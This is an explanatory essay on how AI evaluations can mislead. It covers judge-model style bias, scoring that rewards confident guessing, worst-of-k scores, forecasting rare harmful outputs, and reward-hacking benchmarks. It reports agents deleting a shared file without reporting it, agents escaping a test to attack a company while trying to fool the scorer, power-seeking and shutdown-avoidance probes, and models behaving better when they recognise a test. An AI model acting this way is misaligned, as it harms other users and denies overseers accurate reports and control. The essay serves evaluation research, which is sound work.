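Developers often evaluate answers to open-ended requests by asking a language model which of two answers is better. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined one such test, Arena-Hard-Auto. It has 500 questions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. A model's score is the share of these comparisons it wins.

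Feuer and colleagues had each of four judges grade five qualities and give an overall verdict. They then correlated each grade with the overall score across the tested models and averaged the correlations over the judges.

| Quality | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdicts. The judge produced all the grades, so one general impression could have influenced both the style grade and the overall score. A more capable model may also write better and make fewer mistakes, which would explain why correctness correlates with the score too.

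A second experiment is more informative because the researchers changed one quality at a time. They took the highest-scoring model's answers, altered them all in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
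| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model that won half of its comparisons would still win about 43% if every answer contained a factual error, but only 2% if every answer had a sarcastic tone. Blandness lowered the win rate even less than the errors did. The comparison makes the judge look somewhat worse than it is, because sarcasm affects a whole answer and the error only one statement. But that one statement may hurt a user who acts on the answer, just as one missed nodule may hurt a patient.

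Human voters seem to partly share this preference. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. The correlations were only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which both use questions with known answers. Chatbot Arena's own correlations with LiveBench and HELM were 0.65 and 0.68. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern fits the evidence that human raters favor typical text.

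The judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may be better at separating style from accuracy, as Gemini 2.5 was when it graded CT reports against a reference. But the newer judges that Fox and colleagues tested often failed to detect missing facts when they had no list of facts to check. An alignment judge could also fail to detect that a fluent answer leaves out a warning, though this is an inference from clinical notes.

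Feuer and colleagues recommend tests with known answers. Their benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with its results. Using known answers removes the judge's taste from the score, but the scoring rule can still reward the wrong behavior.

### Why accuracy rewards a confident guess

Many tests of knowledge give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam on which students fill every blank because wrong answers lose no points. A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever *p* is above zero.

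The paper illustrates this with two models. Model A signals when it is uncertain and never invents an answer, while Model B is similar but always guesses when uncertain. Suppose both can answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing, and B guesses correctly on 10% of the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 730 |
| Wrong | 0 | 270 |
| "I don't know" | 300 | 0 |
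| Accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| Score if each wrong answer costs one point | 700 | 460 |

B has the higher accuracy even though more than a quarter of its answers are false. Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking. Under the penalty rule for doubtful findings, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if a wrong answer loses one point, and more than 90% sure if it loses nine.

A text-overlap score favors a report generator that leaves out a doubtful nodule, while an accuracy score favors a model that makes the opposite mistake by asserting a doubtful fact.

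"I don't know" may be the best reply when a model cannot answer a question, though in early chatbots it was often an empty one. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Rare facts are especially prone to such errors. A model first learns the patterns of a large body of text, before developers train it to be a useful assistant. A birthday follows no pattern that could help the model work it out. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at this first stage should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

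Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They think adding a few special tests for invented facts would not be enough, because developers would still compete on the many tests that reward guessing. They want to change how the established tests are scored instead.

We can calculate how scoring affects the results of a single test, but it is less certain how much this effect explains the behavior of actual models, because that depends on how strongly developers train or select models for high accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers also requires someone to decide how bad each error is, since an invented drug dose does more harm than an invented birthday.

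### Taking the worst of several answers

Most systems choose their words partly at random, so a model may give a dangerous answer to a question it has previously answered well. Averaging the scores of many answers hides the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, therefore includes a worst-of-*k* score. This is the lowest score among *k* answers to each question, averaged over all questions.

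Suppose a good reply scores 0.9 and a dangerous one 0.1, and the model gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time on every question. Its average score is 0.86, which looks reassuring. But the chance that at least one of 16 replies is dangerous is:

$$1 - 0.95^{16} = 0.56$$

The worst-of-16 score is therefore only 0.45. The dangerous replies were as common before, but the average had diluted them.

The worst-of-16 score hardly reflects failures confined to a few questions. Suppose another model always gives a dangerous reply to one question in 100 and a good reply to the others. Its average and worst-of-16 scores are both 0.892. Asking the other 99 questions more often reveals nothing about the hundredth, and if the test omits that question, the failure affects neither score.

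### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict how a model would respond to queries that were not in a test. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. The share of attempts that produce the harmful behavior is the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure this probability to see how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if its first answer was safe.

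The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, either by generating many answers or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
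5. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

If *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line, the forecast for the highest score among *n* queries, $\psi_n$, and its probability, $p_n$, are:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line, and the researchers assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern.

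On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln *p* by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is one half. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts.

| Highest one in | Elicitation probability | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 0.00000001 | −2.91 |
| 1,000 queries | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 queries | 0.01 | −1.53 |
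| 100,000 queries | 0.1 | −0.83 |

A tester who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the line predicts that one query in 100,000 will produce the harmful behavior one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it measures the frequency of queries that reliably cause the failure. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. It can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

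### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets.

They also tried a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

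| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Typical queries predicted the most dangerous ones poorly, especially for behavior frequency, where the bell curve's forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1,000. The line was more accurate, and its forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

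Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute, but real harmful answers can be worded in many ways. For a more realistic test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers per query with Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time. A keyword is only a rough sign that the instructions in an answer would work.

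The method also applies to models that behave badly without a malicious user. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no prompt in the smaller test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it carries out a task.

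The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same population as the queries the model receives in use. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's replies or a customer finds a new use for the model. The researchers never tested a forecast for a set more than 1,000 times larger than the sample, because checking a forecast requires testing the larger set too. They believe the line would extend smoothly to billions of queries. But a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000, and any error in the slope of a line fitted to ten points causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended.

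### Scenarios that give an agent a chance to cheat

Testers can construct rare situations instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that earns a high score or meets the literal goal of a task but defeats its purpose. The company gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which each model takes such a shortcut.

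*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios. An agent has to free up space in file storage that several teams share. It deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting the deletion. The disk has more space, so a score based only on free space would count this as a success.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
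|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal.

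These rates do not estimate how often the agents cheat in ordinary use. Cheating in use depends both on how often a situation of each kind occurs and on how often the agent cheats in it:

$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_k (\text{share of uses in situation } k) \times (\text{cheating rate in situation } k)$$

The tracker measures the second factor for 25 situations and weights them equally, as a macro-average does with common and rare diseases. Suppose only one use in 1,000 offers an opportunity to cheat like those in the scenarios. In a million uses, a model that cheats on 4.1% of these opportunities would cheat 41 times, and one that cheats on 62.8% would cheat 628 times. If one use in 20 offers an opportunity, the figures become 2,050 and 31,400. A customer cannot tell from the tracker which of these calculations applies.

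A model with a lower cheating rate in testing could even cheat more in practice. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in only one of them has a rate of 4%, and a model that always cheats in only two has a rate of 8%. If the first model cheats on a routine coding task and the second cheats in two situations that hardly ever occur, the second model will cheat less in practice.

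Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. The reports come from real work, but nobody has verified them. A language model labeled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, but this is not the rate across all uses because the collection does not count the times agents did their work properly. Users also seldom report what they do not notice, so successful deception is probably underrepresented.

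### Lessons from radiology

Giving every case the same normal report was a useful baseline for radiology models, and alignment tests can use equally simple baselines. A model that refuses every request never gives dangerous instructions, and an agent that abandons every task never cheats on one. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no factual errors. Using such baselines as a general rule for alignment tests is an inference from the medical cases.

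Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A model that always complies handles 99% of the requests correctly. A model that always refuses gives no dangerous answers, but it also refuses all 990 harmless requests. Each does very well on one measure without telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A safety test should therefore report how often a model gives dangerous answers and how often it refuses unnecessarily, and a new model should beat both fixed strategies.

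Radiology researchers also measured recall separately for the rarest findings. The alignment counterpart, again by inference, is to publish separate results for each kind of risky situation. Gray Swan does part of this by releasing its data for each of the test's 11 environments. Small numbers are a problem here too. Faisal reports that the company runs each variant of a scenario five times, and a model that never cheats in five runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to 45%.

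Some alignment sources already distinguish failures by severity. Jones and colleagues argue that for the gravest risks a single failure can be catastrophic, so they forecast the chance of at least one. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* sorts its reports into four levels of harm, with 40.7% negligible and 3.4% severe. If a minor incident counts as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, the severe incidents make up 62% of the total harm. These weights are only an example, and choosing them is harder than in radiology, where doctors can at least judge how a missed finding would affect a patient.

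A cheating rate without severity weights can treat very different events as equal. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. A simple count of runs with cheating would give this attack the same weight as the deleted file.

UK AISI already follows the last lesson by counting its monitor's misses and false alarms separately. For models, the equivalent counts are dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals.

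### Where the comparison fails

A radiology test has a reference report, however incomplete, but often no document lists everything an agent should and should not have done. UK AISI used rules instead, counting it as cheating when a model went outside the permitted scope or did something explicitly forbidden. Models do not reliably identify their own violations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's tests took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterward, they called the behavior wrong less than half the time.

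Another solution is to create the missing answer in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a set of coding and computer tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one without relying on a judge model. Planted errors similarly gave Corbière and colleagues a known answer in CT reports. The program probably misses shortcuts that nobody planted. Efroni also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, to test whether a warning prevents only the cheating it describes or other kinds as well.

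Radiologists' reports also give a rough idea of how common each finding is, but nobody knows how often users will give a model a chance to cheat, or what share of requests will come from people who want to do harm. Alignment testing therefore has no firm basis for setting weights by prevalence, as CRG does. Records of earlier use can provide an estimate, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but a more capable model may attract new kinds of use.

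Finally, a nodule is in the image whether or not anyone is testing the radiology model. A language model may detect signs of a test and behave better than it would in use. Suppose it recognizes a share *g* of the tests and never cheats in those, but cheats at a rate *r* in the others. The measured rate is:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-g)\,r$$

If a model cheats 20% of the time in use, but recognizes 80% of its tests and does not cheat on those, its measured cheating rate will be 4%. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 20%. They would not help the forecasting method either, because queries the model recognizes as tests do not represent the ones it gets in use. If a new model has a lower measured cheating rate than its predecessor, it may cheat less or it may recognize more of the tests, and evaluators cannot tell which from the rate alone.
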